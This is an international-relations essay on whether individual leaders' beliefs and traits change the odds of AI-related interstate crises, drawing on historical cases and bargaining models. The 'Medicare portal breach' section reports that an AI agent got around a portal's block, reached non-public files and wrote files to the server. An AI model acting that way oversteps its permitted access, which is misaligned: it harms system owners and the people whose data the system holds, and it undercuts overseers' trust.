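# How Much Individual Leaders Matter in Forecasting International Crises over AI

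## What leader idiosyncrasy is and why it matters to AI forecasts

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often depend on whether one government would use force to stop another's AI project. A president or party leader would give that order, and two people in the same office might decide differently. Leader idiosyncrasy is the difference between what one person does in office and what a plausible replacement would do in the same circumstances. Forecasters usually ask what "the United States" or "China" would do, given its power and fears, rather than what a particular leader would do.

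Some writing on AI strategy already implies that individual leaders matter. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rival powers would sabotage any project that promised one state lasting dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Most of their argument is about what "states" will do, but they write that "some leaders" may contemplate missile strikes on data centres. If only some leaders would consider a strike, its probability depends partly on who holds office at the time.

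### The replacement test

China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s offers a fairly close historical parallel. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) used declassified documents to trace how Washington responded. One adviser recalled that President John F. Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be perhaps the worst event of the decade. His officials asked Moscow to help them act against the programme. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rebuffed them, they explored military action without Soviet help, including air attacks and a commando raid from Taiwan. Lyndon Johnson became president after Kennedy's assassination in November 1963, and China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964 without American interference.

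The political scientist Rachel Whitlark attributes the contrast to the two men's beliefs. Kennedy thought the spread of nuclear weapons would be catastrophic and doubted that the United States could deter a nuclear-armed Mao. Johnson, new to foreign affairs, had more faith in deterrence. Volpe (2018), in *Article Review 91*, finds much of this convincing but has some reservations about the account of Johnson. Kennedy had already ordered the feasibility studies, so the fact that Johnson didn't order his own is weak evidence that he never considered an attack. Johnson did discuss one with his top advisers on 15 September 1964, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. They tentatively decided against an unprovoked strike by the United States alone and agreed to explore joint action with the Soviet Union.

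To apply the replacement test, a forecaster asks what Kennedy would have done in Johnson's place that September. The replacement has to be plausible, such as a vice-president, a defeated candidate or a rival in the same ruling party. The circumstances also have to match, and most historical comparisons are weak on this point because circumstances change from one leader to the next. The result also depends on which decision the forecaster compares. Whitlark separates considering force from using it, and on the evidence above the two presidents differed more clearly in considering it. Neither attacked, so a forecaster who compares only the use of force would see no difference between them.

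Leader idiosyncrasy differs from irrationality, though the two are easy to confuse. In Whitlark's account, a leader's beliefs feed into a cost-benefit calculation, so two presidents can both reason soundly and reach different answers because one expects a Chinese bomb to do more harm. A mistake also need not be particular to one leader. Before China's 1964 test, American intelligence analysts would have given any president the same wrong estimate, because they presumed that China's first weapon would use plutonium. They were startled to find that it used highly enriched uranium.

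A leader who deliberately keeps rivals guessing may still have settled intentions. The familiar example of unpredictability as a tactic is Richard Nixon's "madman theory", the idea that an enemy would yield to a president who seemed capable of anything. Such a tactic is idiosyncratic only if whoever would have held office instead would not have used it. Many idiosyncratic leaders are predictable. Kennedy, for example, had voiced his fears about nuclear proliferation long before he acted on them as president.

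The choice of replacement determines how much party ideology affects the comparison. If a president is compared with the opponent he beat, the difference reflects both the person and the party. Using his own vice-president instead removes most of the party's effect. Kennedy and Johnson were both Democrats, and McGeorge Bundy served both men as national security assistant, so neither party nor a change in that post explains much of the contrast between them.

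The main difficulty in this case is that the incentives of the office may explain President Johnson's restraint. By the late summer of 1964 he had an election campaign to run, and his administration wanted to avoid a direct confrontation. The Soviets were still unresponsive. Robert Johnson, a State Department official, had concluded by late 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not pose a major threat to American interests, and the president's circle came to believe, as Burr and Richelson put it, that the United States could live with it. Had Kennedy survived, he would have faced the same Soviet refusal, the same analysis and presumably the same election, and he might have held back as well. To the extent that he would have, Johnson's restraint resulted from the circumstances of the presidency in 1964 rather than from his own traits.

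### Three levels of explanation and the unitary actor

Scholars of international relations sort the causes of war into three levels, which *The Determinants of War in International Relations* (Lopez and Johnson, 2017) surveys. The individual level covers psychology, such as a leader's beliefs, personality and reading of an opponent. The domestic level covers features of the state, such as its type of regime and the design of its bureaucracy. The international level covers conditions above any one state, chiefly anarchy, meaning the absence of a government over governments, and the distribution of power. A strike on a rival's data centre could have causes at all three levels: a leader who believes that superintelligence is a year away, a command system that carries out the order without much argument, and a shift in power with no higher authority to protect the losing side.

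The unitary actor, a state modelled as one decision-maker with one set of preferences, comes largely from work at the international level. Kenneth Waltz, who set out the three levels in 1959, rejected human nature as an explanation for war because a fixed trait cannot explain why there is war at some times and peace at others. In his *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he also left out leaders and domestic arrangements in order to explain broad patterns such as the recurrence of war. Lopez and Johnson note that many researchers who build game-theoretic models treat the state as one actor for convenience, though some mean it as a claim about how the world works. The bargaining model of war, which is used to explain why states fight when a deal would spare both sides the losses of war, can take either a leader or a whole state as its player.

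According to Breuning (2022), in *Investigating Leaders*, the habit assumes that states respond in similar ways to the same incentives and differ only in their capabilities. She also corrects the common account that scholars dropped leaders after Waltz and rediscovered them in the 2000s. Researchers in foreign policy analysis, a neighbouring field, kept studying leaders' beliefs and traits throughout, but the two groups largely ignored each other's work.

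Writers on AI also tend to treat states as single actors. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how "the U.S." could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries if powerful AI gave it a decisive advantage. Without such a promise, adversaries might start a preventive war. A single actor would have to prove that it meant what it said, but an actual government has the further difficulty that the president who makes the promise may no longer be in office when the country gains the advantage.

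### What counts as an AI-related crisis

An AI-related international crisis is a confrontation between states that raises the risk of force and whose cause or development depends on AI systems, their inputs or their expected effects. This excludes a dispute between a government and an AI company, and a war in which one army uses AI only for logistics.

One kind of AI crisis is a preventive attack on a rival's AI project, or sabotage of it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that starts with espionage, then moves to covert tampering with training runs or model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI system), open cyberattacks on cooling and power, physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, calls a similar standoff "Threat of Sabotage". It stays stable only while countries can see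 into and disrupt each other's projects, and neither condition is sure to last.

The motive for such an attack depends on beliefs that nobody can yet check. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead. Some analysts fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers and so remove its nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such attempts, even by a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues add that unfounded fears of a first strike could still make states quick to attack. A leader who agrees with Fearon would read the same intelligence report very differently from one who agrees with the pessimists.

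A second kind of crisis is a confrontation over export controls. Advanced AI depends on specialised chips that few companies can make, and Taiwan is at the centre of production. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to guard these chips as they guard enriched uranium. Export controls are ordinary policy, but they would become a crisis if the country cut off from chips responded with a blockade, a seizure or a threat of force.

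AI can also affect a crisis that began over something else, through the advice leaders take or the weapons they use. Rendall and colleagues worry that automation will shorten the time for decisions, and that officials under pressure will rely too heavily on AI judgements that miss things people grasp intuitively. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The scenarios in *The Prompt War* (2025) go further and replace the leader with a language model. It is prompted to act as the leader of "Country A", a nuclear-armed major power, in situations such as a neighbour's drift towards a rival alliance.

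The remaining kind of crisis begins when an AI agent, a system that acts on its own to complete a task, breaks into computers in another country. This happened on a small scale in 2026.

### The Medicare portal breach

At a press conference in New York, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that an agent belonging to the American company OpenAI had got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). On 18 June, OpenAI's researchers had set an internal model to study public spending on medicine. When the portal blocked its requests, the model got around the block, reached non-public files and wrote its own files to the server. One journalist asked whether the AI had started this itself or whether "a state actor" was behind it. Any government would have to settle that question before deciding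 how to respond.

Australia's government had little chance to ask about OpenAI's Medicare breach at the time. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) bases its timeline on emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September the company emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email and about three months after it happened.

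Australia's response was stern but limited. Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern" and set up a taskforce. Richard Marles, acting prime minister while Albanese was abroad, called the breach utterly unacceptable but its impact "relatively minor" because the agent had reached only aggregated statistics (Xinhua, *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and Albanese then described the company as constructive and open (Xinhua, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026).

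This was not an international crisis by the definition above, because the dispute was between a government and a foreign company and nobody raised the prospect of force. It also shows little sign of idiosyncrasy. The harm was slight and the company came from an allied country, so most plausible Australian prime ministers would probably have done something similar. Marles and Albanese took the same line, but this is weak evidence because they belong to one government. The case would look different if the agent had come from a Chinese laboratory and the files from an American military network. A leader would then have to judge, on thin evidence and after months of silence, whether an intrusion was an accident or an attack, and people differ in how they make such judgements.

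### Base rates, disputes and conditional probabilities

To estimate how likely such a crisis is, forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often the event has happened in comparable cases. Lopez and Johnson put the base rate for war between states at about 1 in 14,000 possible pairs of countries per year. Some 195 countries make nearly 19,000 pairs, which implies one or two pairs at war in a typical year. This rate would be a poor estimate for the United States and China, because most pairs are countries like Bolivia and Latvia that have nothing to fight about. Great-power rivals belong in a comparison group where war is more common.

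A common definition of war also requires at least 1,000 battle deaths within twelve months, which leaves few cases to learn from. Researchers therefore often count militarised interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. A naval blockade qualifies even if no one dies, but a tariff does not. The Medicare breach would not qualify either, and secret sabotage of a training run fits the category badly, so a base rate drawn from these disputes probably misses the lower rungs of the sabotage ladder.

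Forecasters can account for a leader with conditional probabilities, which give the chance of one thing if another is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a strike on a rival's data centres is 6% if candidate A holds office and 2% if candidate B does, and that each is equally likely to win. The forecast before the election is 4%. If A wins, it rises to 6%, and four of those six percentage points are leader-specific risk, which would disappear if B replaced A. This works only if the two figures describe the candidates under the same conditions. Voters may elect a hawk because danger has already grown, and crises would then be more common under hawks even if the hawks didn't cause them.

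Scholars disagree about how much a state's behaviour depends on who leads it. Those who treat states as single actors explain behaviour mainly by relative power and the other pressures on a country, and expect a change of leader to alter little. Others emphasise the leader's own beliefs and character, as Whitlark's *All Options on the Table* does for preventive attacks against nuclear programmes. A third group holds that institutions determine how much a leader matters, because the same person can do far more in a system where nobody can refuse the leader's orders or remove the leader from power.

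## The case for treating states as single actors

Kenneth Waltz is usually cited to justify leaving leaders out of explanations of war, but his two main books support the practice to different degrees. In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), he traced the recurrence of war to anarchy, writing that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it" (quoted in James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War*, 1995). He still left room for individuals, since anarchy could make war possible while a particular person started a particular war. Ray (2001) notes in *Integrating Levels of Analysis in World Politics* that Waltz readily combined leaders, governments and the international system in one explanation.

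In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz compared states to companies. An economist can explain prices in a competitive market without looking inside each firm, because firms that price badly lose money and either change or close. Waltz thought a theory of government bureaucracies could not replace a theory of states as actors, just as a theory of the firm could not replace a theory of the market. He called supposing otherwise "a mistake no competent economist would make". Ray doubts that economists separate the two so sharply, since some now study incentives inside firms. The analogy also limits what a forecaster can take from Waltz. A theory of markets explains how prices generally behave but gives little help in predicting what one company will do next year. Waltz's theory likewise gives little help in predicting whether Washington or Beijing would attack a data centre in 2028.

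The case for treating states as single actors can rest on either of two claims, which are easily confused. The strong claim is that leaders do not matter, because anyone who could plausibly have held the office would have done much the same. The modest claim is that leaders do matter, but nobody can predict well enough how, so a forecaster does best to treat their differences as noise, meaning random variation around a forecast built on structural factors.

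After decades studying how leaders misread each other, the political scientist Robert Jervis came close to the modest claim in *Do Leaders Matter and How Would We Know?* (2013). He called the question "as familiar as it is difficult to answer" and stressed how little even well-matched comparisons can prove. Jervis reviewed the American presidents since the Cold War and concluded that nobody can clearly infer that their individual differences explain much of the country's foreign policy. Because this conclusion rests on weak evidence, it leaves open whether the differences were small or merely hard to detect. Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo, two of his former students, describe the article in a roundtable that opens with Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*.

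### Rivalry

The first argument for the single-actor view starts from anarchy. No higher authority protects states, so a state that neglects its security loses ground to those that do not. Leaders either foresee this or learn it from a defeat, and they end up making similar choices whatever they wanted before taking office. Waltz argued that if very different governments keep producing the same result, something outside them must be limiting what they can do. Murray, in *The Role of National Leaders in Foreign Policy*, applies the point to American presidents, who face the same distrust between states whether they are Democrats or Republicans. The argument does not assume that leaders are wicked. Waltz, in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, notes that even the older realist Hans Morgenthau counted the desire for scarce goods as one of two roots of conflict.

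American history gives the argument some support. Dwight Eisenhower campaigned in 1952 on rolling back communism and then kept the existing policy of containing it. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had also called for a more dynamic policy during the campaign. But as Jervis recounts in *Theories of International Relations*, Dulles told the National Security Council in December 1954 that he had learned from experience it was not easy to go much further. Jervis (2017) adds in *President Trump and IR Theory* that George W. Bush's later foreign policy was closer to Barack Obama's than to Bush's own early policy.

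But pressure from rivals can rule out some choices without leaving only one. Jervis's own early work gives the example of Winston Churchill, who raised the alarm about Germany soon after Hitler took power, and Neville Chamberlain, who did not reach similar conclusions until March 1939. An essay on the political science site Good Authority borrows a phrase from Jervis to argue that everybody runs when the room is on fire and anybody will do when business is routine, but that a great many situations fall in between and offer several reasonable options. A report that a rival is months away from superintelligence probably belongs in that middle range, because leaders could reasonably disagree about whether it was an emergency.

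Hitler is a harder case for Waltz. Byman and Pollack (2001), in *Let Us Now Praise Great Men*, argue that Britain and France were so eager to compromise that Germany could have won, without a general war, the moderate gains most Germans wanted. Hitler wanted much more than his army command did, so rivalry between states does not by itself explain the war he started.

### Fearon's bargaining model

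Rivalry can explain why states arm and quarrel, but not why they fight when a deal would spare both sides the losses of war. Fearon modeled this puzzle.

Suppose states A and B are dividing something worth 100. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6, the winner takes everything, and the war costs each side 10. War is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A prefers any settlement that gives it more than 50, and B prefers any that gives A less than 70, since B then keeps more than 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better than war for both.

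Fearon calls the set of deals that both sides prefer to war the bargaining range. If the prize is worth 1 and A wins with probability *p*, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, where the *c* terms are the two sides' costs of war. Its width is the sum of those costs, so such a deal exists as long as war costs anything.

The model unexpectedly supports the single-actor view, because a change of leader mostly changes the terms of the deal. The cost terms already include how much a government cares about the prize. If A's new leader is a hawk who counts the cost of war as only 2, A will hold out for at least 58. The range shrinks to 58–70 but does not disappear, so the hawk gets a better bargain and still has no reason to fight.

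This result assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake and that the prize can be divided. Fearon compares leaders who do enjoy it to compulsive gamblers and doubts that there have been many such leaders, though Hitler may have been one. He thinks the prize can usually be divided because states can add money or link the dispute to other issues. In 1898, for example, President William McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

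### How ordinary leaders still reach war

Fearon finds two main reasons sensible leaders may fail to agree on a deal within the bargaining range. One is that they have private information and a reason to lie about it. Suppose A makes a demand that B must either accept or fight, and A does not know B's costs of fighting. If those costs are 10, B will accept any demand up to 70. If they are only 2, B will accept no more than 62. A can demand 62 and be sure of getting it. But if A thinks there is a 75% chance that B's costs are 10, demanding 70 is worth 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 50 = 65 on average, where 50 is the value of war to A. That is more than 62, so a sensible A makes the larger demand and accepts a one-in-four risk of war.

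B cannot remove that risk by announcing that it will fight, because it would announce the same thing if it meant to back down. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Germany's foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a government has to do something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops, but doing so can bring war closer.

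Secrets about strength have the same effect. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had a plan based on better intelligence, and revealing the plan would have ruined it. An AI developer with a secret lead would have a similar problem.

Fearon's other explanation for war is a shift in power. Suppose the 100 now arrives at 10 a year for ten years, and a war today would decide who gets all of it. War today is still worth 30 to B. But A's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.9 next year, when 90 will be left. War would then be worth 0.1 × 90 − 10 = −1 to B, so A could demand everything and B would give in. The most A can offer now to keep the peace is this year's 10, which is less than the 30 B expects from war, so B attacks.

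Both sides would have done better with a 60–40 split for the whole ten years, but A cannot commit itself to keeping one. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks more out of fear of the peace it will have to accept later than out of fear of being attacked.

Writers on AI usually rely on this shift-of-power argument. Hendrycks and colleagues do so implicitly when they predict that rivals would sabotage a leading project. The argument suits AI because it applies even when both governments agree on the facts and understand each other's motives, as long as the change in power is large enough and promises can't be enforced. Powell (2006) found that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down in several kinds of dispute, and superintelligence would cause a very large and rapid one. Fearon also notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid attack by giving away part of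 its new strength, which for AI would presumably mean sharing models or computing power.

The weak point of this argument is that B acts on a forecast. In this example B should attack if it expects A's chance of winning to rise above two-thirds, so a leader who expects 70% attacks and one who expects 65% waits. Under a strict definition of rationality, two people with the same information should reach the same estimate. Fearon allows that real leaders often would not, because the question is too complex, and that this may cause more disagreements about power than private information does. So although war does not require an unusual leader, a different leader in B might have avoided it. Fearon also concedes that anarchy and private information are always present, so they alone cannot explain why bargaining fails in one crisis and succeeds in another.

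### Selection

Another argument is that a country's potential leaders tend to be alike because of how they are selected. Only a few routes lead to the top, and the parties, voters and rivals along them reward similar qualities and remove people who seem reckless or strange. Those who survive have also spent years learning how their country's officials think. The person in office therefore resembles the plausible replacements, and the narrower that pool is, the less the leader can differ from them.

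According to *Why Most Leaders Are Replaceable (Even Thomas Jefferson)* (2013), Gautam Mukunda's Leader Filtration Theory predicts that leaders with long relevant experience will have little individual impact, because the system has had time to screen them. Leaders who rise quickly or come from outside are more likely to make a large difference, for good or ill.

Selection narrows the variation among leaders without removing it, and a rare exception can account for much of the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a strike on a rival's AI project would be 2% under nineteen of twenty possible leaders and 40% under the twentieth. The average is 3.9%, and more than half of it comes from that one leader. Parties and voters also select people for their ability to win office, which may be a poor predictor of how they would act on an urgent warning that a rival was about to pull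 ahead.

### Constraint

Leaders also have to act through other people. Legislatures control money, armies carry out orders, and advisers decide much of what a leader sees. Most of these people were there before the leader and expect to remain afterwards, and they tend to prefer existing policy. A leader who wants something very different usually gets a weaker version, or gets it late. Jervis points out that the bureaucracy supplies most of the information and options that reach a president, and wonders whether the CIA would obey an order to resume waterboarding.

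The most ambitious use of this argument concerns the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many people regard as George W. Bush's personal choice. Frank Harvey examined the views of Al Gore, who lost the 2000 election, and of his likely advisers. He concluded that Gore would in all probability have been driven to war as well, according to *Ideology, Realpolitik, and US Foreign Policy*, a review of his book. Jervis calls this the only careful attempt to test the question and thinks the argument is good. Joseph Nye disagrees, writing in The Strategist's *How much does Trump matter?* that Gore would probably have fought in Afghanistan but not in Iraq. Specialists still disagree about this well-documented decision, so a forecaster should not be very confident about how an untested candidate would behave in an AI crisis.

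Continuity between presidents is also weaker evidence of constraint than it looks. Jervis admits that the influence of the bureaucracy is hard to prove because presidents and officials have mostly wanted similar things. Testing it requires a leader who strongly wants something else. He thought Donald Trump's election might provide a test, but warned that Trump's views seemed weakly held, in which case continuity would prove little. Constraint also varies a great deal between countries, so an argument based on American presidents may not apply to a personalist regime, where the people who might object owe their jobs to the leader.

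### Averaging and the noise defence

Over a long enough period, differences between leaders may cancel out as cautious leaders follow bold ones, so that the long-run trend depends on wealth, geography and technology. If leaders' effects are independent, the typical error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of leaders. For example, if each leader typically raises or lowers the yearly risk of a crisis by about 4 percentage points, an average over sixteen leaders will typically be off by about 1 percentage point.

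A forecast about AI over the next five years may cover only one or two leaders in each country, so their individual effects have little chance to cancel out. Those effects also aren't independent, because each leader inherits the last one's wars and treaties. A calmer successor would not cancel out a large war. Nye notes that studies of companies and laboratory groups sometimes put the effect of leadership at 10% or 15%, and argues that even small choices, made early, can lead to very different outcomes later.

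The noise defence still holds despite this objection, because it concerns what a forecaster can know. *People Do Matter*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of Byman and Pollack's article, reports that most theorists will admit, if pressed, that individuals sometimes matter. Some of them leave individuals out because their influence does not fit general rules. Forecasters have a sound statistical reason to do the same. Suppose the risk under a particular leader typically differs from the average by 1 percentage point, while an analyst's estimate of that difference is typically wrong by 3. A forecaster who trusts the analyst will be off by about 3 points, compared with about 1 for a forecaster who ignores the leader.

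Byman and Pollack reply that individuals influence events in regular ways. They offer thirteen hypotheses, including that leaders with grandiose visions are more likely to destabilise the international system. If traits like this can be measured before a crisis and predict behaviour, then some of what is treated as noise is useful information. Researchers have tested this using data on leaders' earlier lives.

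Even a forecaster who accepts the noise defence should not replace all possible leaders with one average leader. In the shift-of-power example, B attacks if its leader expects A's chance of winning to rise above two-thirds. Suppose the estimates of B's possible leaders are spread evenly between 0.60 and 0.70. The average leader expects 0.65 and waits, so a single-actor model puts the chance of war at zero, even though a third of the possible leaders would attack.

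## The case that a leader's beliefs and character change the decision

Byman and Pollack argue that human nature differs from person to person, contrary to Waltz's view that it is too constant to explain war. Some people are far more aggressive, vain or cautious than others, so differences between leaders could explain why their states act differently.

They open with a case that comes close to a replacement test. In January 1762 Austria, France and Russia had nearly defeated Prussia. Then Russia's ruler Elizabeth, who detested Prussia, died. Her successor, Peter, idolised the Prussian king, Frederick the Great, made peace at once and ordered his armies home. Russia's power and geography were the same as a few weeks earlier, so they cannot explain the reversal.

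Byman and Pollack expect individual leaders to matter most when one person holds most of the power, when pressures from abroad, domestic politics and the bureaucracy conflict or are unclear, and when circumstances are changing fast. Kaarbo (2018), in *Personality and International Politics*, also lists decisions that involve trade-offs or symbolism. A warning that a rival was close to superintelligence would probably meet most of these conditions in any country, since the evidence would be ambiguous and time would be short, though how much power one person held would vary by country.

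Their evidence is weaker than their argument. They chose cases in which the individual's influence was obvious, such as Hitler and Napoleon, because they wanted to generate hypotheses rather than test them. They also admit that reckless leaders who never went to war may have escaped notice. Later researchers have tried to do better by picking one belief or trait, measuring it as it stood before the leader took office, and comparing what different leaders did.

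### Beliefs about where threats come from

In *Transformative Choices* (2009) and *Leaders at War* (2011), Saunders divides leaders by what they think makes another country dangerous. "Internally focused" leaders believe a state's foreign policy comes from its domestic institutions. "Externally focused" leaders look only at how the state behaves abroad, and think any kind of government might behave that way. When they intervene in a smaller country, internally focused leaders are more willing to try to rebuild its institutions, while externally focused leaders prefer to settle the immediate conflict and leave the institutions alone.

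These beliefs affect decisions by changing how much a leader thinks a reformed country would be worth. They also affect the choices a leader makes before any crisis, such as whom to appoint and which forces to build, and those choices later make one kind of intervention easier than another.

Saunders compares Kennedy and Johnson, using archives from before each man's presidency to avoid inferring their beliefs from the decisions she wants to explain. Kennedy, who was internally focused, interfered deeply in South Vietnam's domestic affairs, while Johnson, who was externally focused, concentrated on defeating aggression from the North.

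Several reviewers of the book point out that the war had also changed between the two presidencies (Logevall, MacDonald and colleagues, 2012, *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 8*). North Vietnam's leaders decided in September 1964 to expand their main forces in the South, and by the following spring they had sent seven more regiments. Kennedy might have responded to those regiments much as Johnson did. Paul MacDonald, one of the reviewers, concludes that leaders' beliefs explain the form of an intervention better than whether it happens.

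The theory also covers few of the AI crises that forecasters worry about. Saunders studies great powers that send at least 1,000 ground troops into smaller countries, and excludes covert operations and attacks using only air or naval power. Sabotage of a Chinese training run or a missile strike on a data centre would fall outside her cases. Her distinction might still apply by analogy. An internally focused American president might fear Chinese superintelligence because of who governs China, and so doubt any agreement that left the Communist Party in charge of it. An externally focused president might accept an agreement that verifiably limited what China did with superintelligence.

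### Concern for reputation

Keren Yarhi-Milo argues in *Who Fights for Reputation* (2018) that leaders high in self-monitoring are more willing to use force to look resolute. Self-monitoring is psychologists' term for how far people adjust their behaviour to manage what others think of them. To measure it, she asked 68 presidential historians to fill in the standard questionnaire on behalf of presidents they had studied. According to Colgan, Martínez Machain and colleagues (2019), in *Roundtable XI-10*, she told the historians to think of each president as he was before his first election and avoided hinting at the foreign policy outcomes she had in mind.

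After allowing for domestic and international conditions, she found that high self-monitoring presidents both took part in and started nearly twice as many militarised interstate disputes as low self-monitors. She expects the trait to matter most among doves, leaders who doubt that force usually works. A hawk may fight for other reasons anyway, but a dove who worries about looking weak may fight over something that would otherwise not seem worth fighting over. So a forecaster who asks only whether a candidate is a hawk could miss a dove who would use force to save face.

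The sample is small. Of the eleven presidents from Truman to George W. Bush, she could classify only seven as clearly high or low self-monitors, and none of them was a low self-monitoring hawk. The data on disputes also do not separate vital crises from minor ones, a distinction her theory depends on. Whitlark, one of the reviewers in Colgan and colleagues, doubts that personality is needed to explain some of the cases. For example, Jimmy Carter took a harder line after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but he had also come to believe the invasion threatened American interests.

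### When a leader gains from war

The bargaining example shows why a leader's concern for image could matter so much. Originally, war was worth 50 to A, and both sides would rather accept any deal that gave A between 50 and 70 than fight.

Suppose A's leader would personally gain something worth 25 from fighting, such as a reputation for toughness or a place in history. War is then worth 50 + 25 = 75 to the leader, who will not settle for less. B will concede at most 70, so no peaceful division remains, even though both countries would still be better off with a deal.

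If the leader's private gain is *g*, the bargaining range runs from 50 + *g* to 70, so its width is 20 − *g*. A private gain of 15 leaves a narrow range, from 65 to 70. Once the gain exceeds 20, the combined cost of war to the two countries, the range disappears. A leader's private gain can therefore eliminate the deal that, in Fearon's argument, always exists as long as war is costly.

A leader who underestimates the cost of war narrows the range, just as the hawk in the earlier example did by caring less about that cost. This mistake alone cannot close the range, because even a leader who thinks war has no cost will accept 60. The range can close if the leader also overrates the army. For example, a leader who puts A's chance of winning at 0.75 and the cost at 2 expects 73 from war and will refuse everything B is willing to offer.

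A private stake leaves more room for diplomacy than a mistaken belief in victory does, because B may be able to satisfy the stake without conceding much. If a deal included a summit and signing ceremony that A's leader valued at 10, that leader would accept 65 instead of 75, and an agreement would be possible again.

### Narcissism

*Leader Narcissism, Inflated Self-Image Maintenance, and War Duration* (Harden, 2021) describes leaders with a private stake of this kind. It studies grandiose narcissism, a personality trait that everyone has to some degree, not a clinical disorder. People high in it want to promote and protect an inflated self-image. Harden argues that in a war they put looking tough and competent ahead of the country's interests, overestimate their own powers of persuasion, and take an enemy's refusal personally. In a later interview, *On Narcissism and War* (2022), he adds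 that they keep raising their demands and fail to adjust to bad news from the front.

Richard Nixon's handling of Vietnam illustrates the argument. Nixon described a North Vietnamese offensive as a test "clearly designed to take the measure of me". His advisers repeatedly gave him reasons to doubt his strategy, but he kept returning to bombing and pressure through Moscow and Beijing. Dwight Eisenhower, who scores low on narcissism, also inherited an Asian war from a Democrat, and reached an armistice in Korea about six months after taking office. But the comparison makes Eisenhower look somewhat better than he should. His government had a plan to use atomic weapons against China if talks failed, and the Soviet leaders who succeeded Stalin were tired of the war. Nixon faced an enemy that would not compromise on its main demands.

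Harden also tested the argument statistically. He scored the narcissism of nineteen presidents, from William McKinley to George W. Bush, using ratings by biographers and other experts of what each man was like five years before his inauguration. Across eleven wars between 1897 and 2008, the United States fought for longer under more narcissistic presidents. In a separate analysis, the odds that the country was at war in a given year were about 3.6 times as high under a president who scored one standard deviation higher, which is about the gap between an average president and Franklin Roosevelt. The standard error implies a 95% interval for that ratio of roughly 1.5 to 8.5.

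Even that wide interval probably understates the uncertainty, because successive years of one war are not independent evidence. Johnson and Nixon, who rank first and third for narcissism, account for about 45% of the days at war in the data, and nearly all of those days were in the Vietnam War. The result holds under a control that in effect singles out Vietnam, but eleven wars are too few for controls to do much. There are also large exceptions, such as Theodore Roosevelt, who ranks second but spent no days at war as president, and Harry Truman, who scores below average but spent 1,063.

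The Association for Psychological Science's *Hail to the Narcissist* describes research, based on experts' ratings, that linked grandiose narcissism to overall greatness in presidential performance. Forecasters therefore should not assume that a leader whom historians admire would be safer in a crisis.

### Risk tolerance, illness and age

Byman and Pollack illustrate risk tolerance with two dictators. When Soviet support for both collapsed, Saddam Hussein of Iraq seized Kuwait, while Hafiz al-Asad of Syria moderated his policies and joined the American-led coalition against Iraq. Byman and Pollack suggest estimating a leader's appetite for risk from how the leader handled similar situations before taking power.

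A small difference in caution between leaders can change the chance of war, even if neither loves gambling. In the earlier example of private information, A could safely demand 62, or demand 70, which would yield 65 on average but carry a one-in-four chance of war. A leader who cares only about the average would demand 70, while a slightly cautious leader would take the certain 62 and avoid the risk of war.

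Illness can change a leader's judgement during a term. In *Presidential Leadership, Illness, and Decision Making* (2008), the political scientist Rose McDermott argues that disease, ageing and medication affect attention, emotion and how far ahead a person thinks. Her cases include Woodrow Wilson, who had a severe stroke in October 1919 during his fight to get the Senate to approve the League of Nations, and Kennedy, whose illnesses and treatments she believes affected his meeting with Khrushchev in Vienna in 1961. It is hard to show what either man would have done in good health, and Wilson was already stubborn before his stroke.

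Age is much easier to observe. McDermott and two colleagues found that older men who lead democracies are more likely to start conflicts, a pattern Harden attributes to concern about their legacy. In Harden's own data, age was only weakly associated with being at war. Illness is harder for forecasters to account for because governments often hide it, so a profile drawn up before an election may be wrong two years later.

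### Assessing character at a distance

Researchers cannot usually give a head of government a personality test. Besides reading archives and surveying historians, they analyse the leader's own words.

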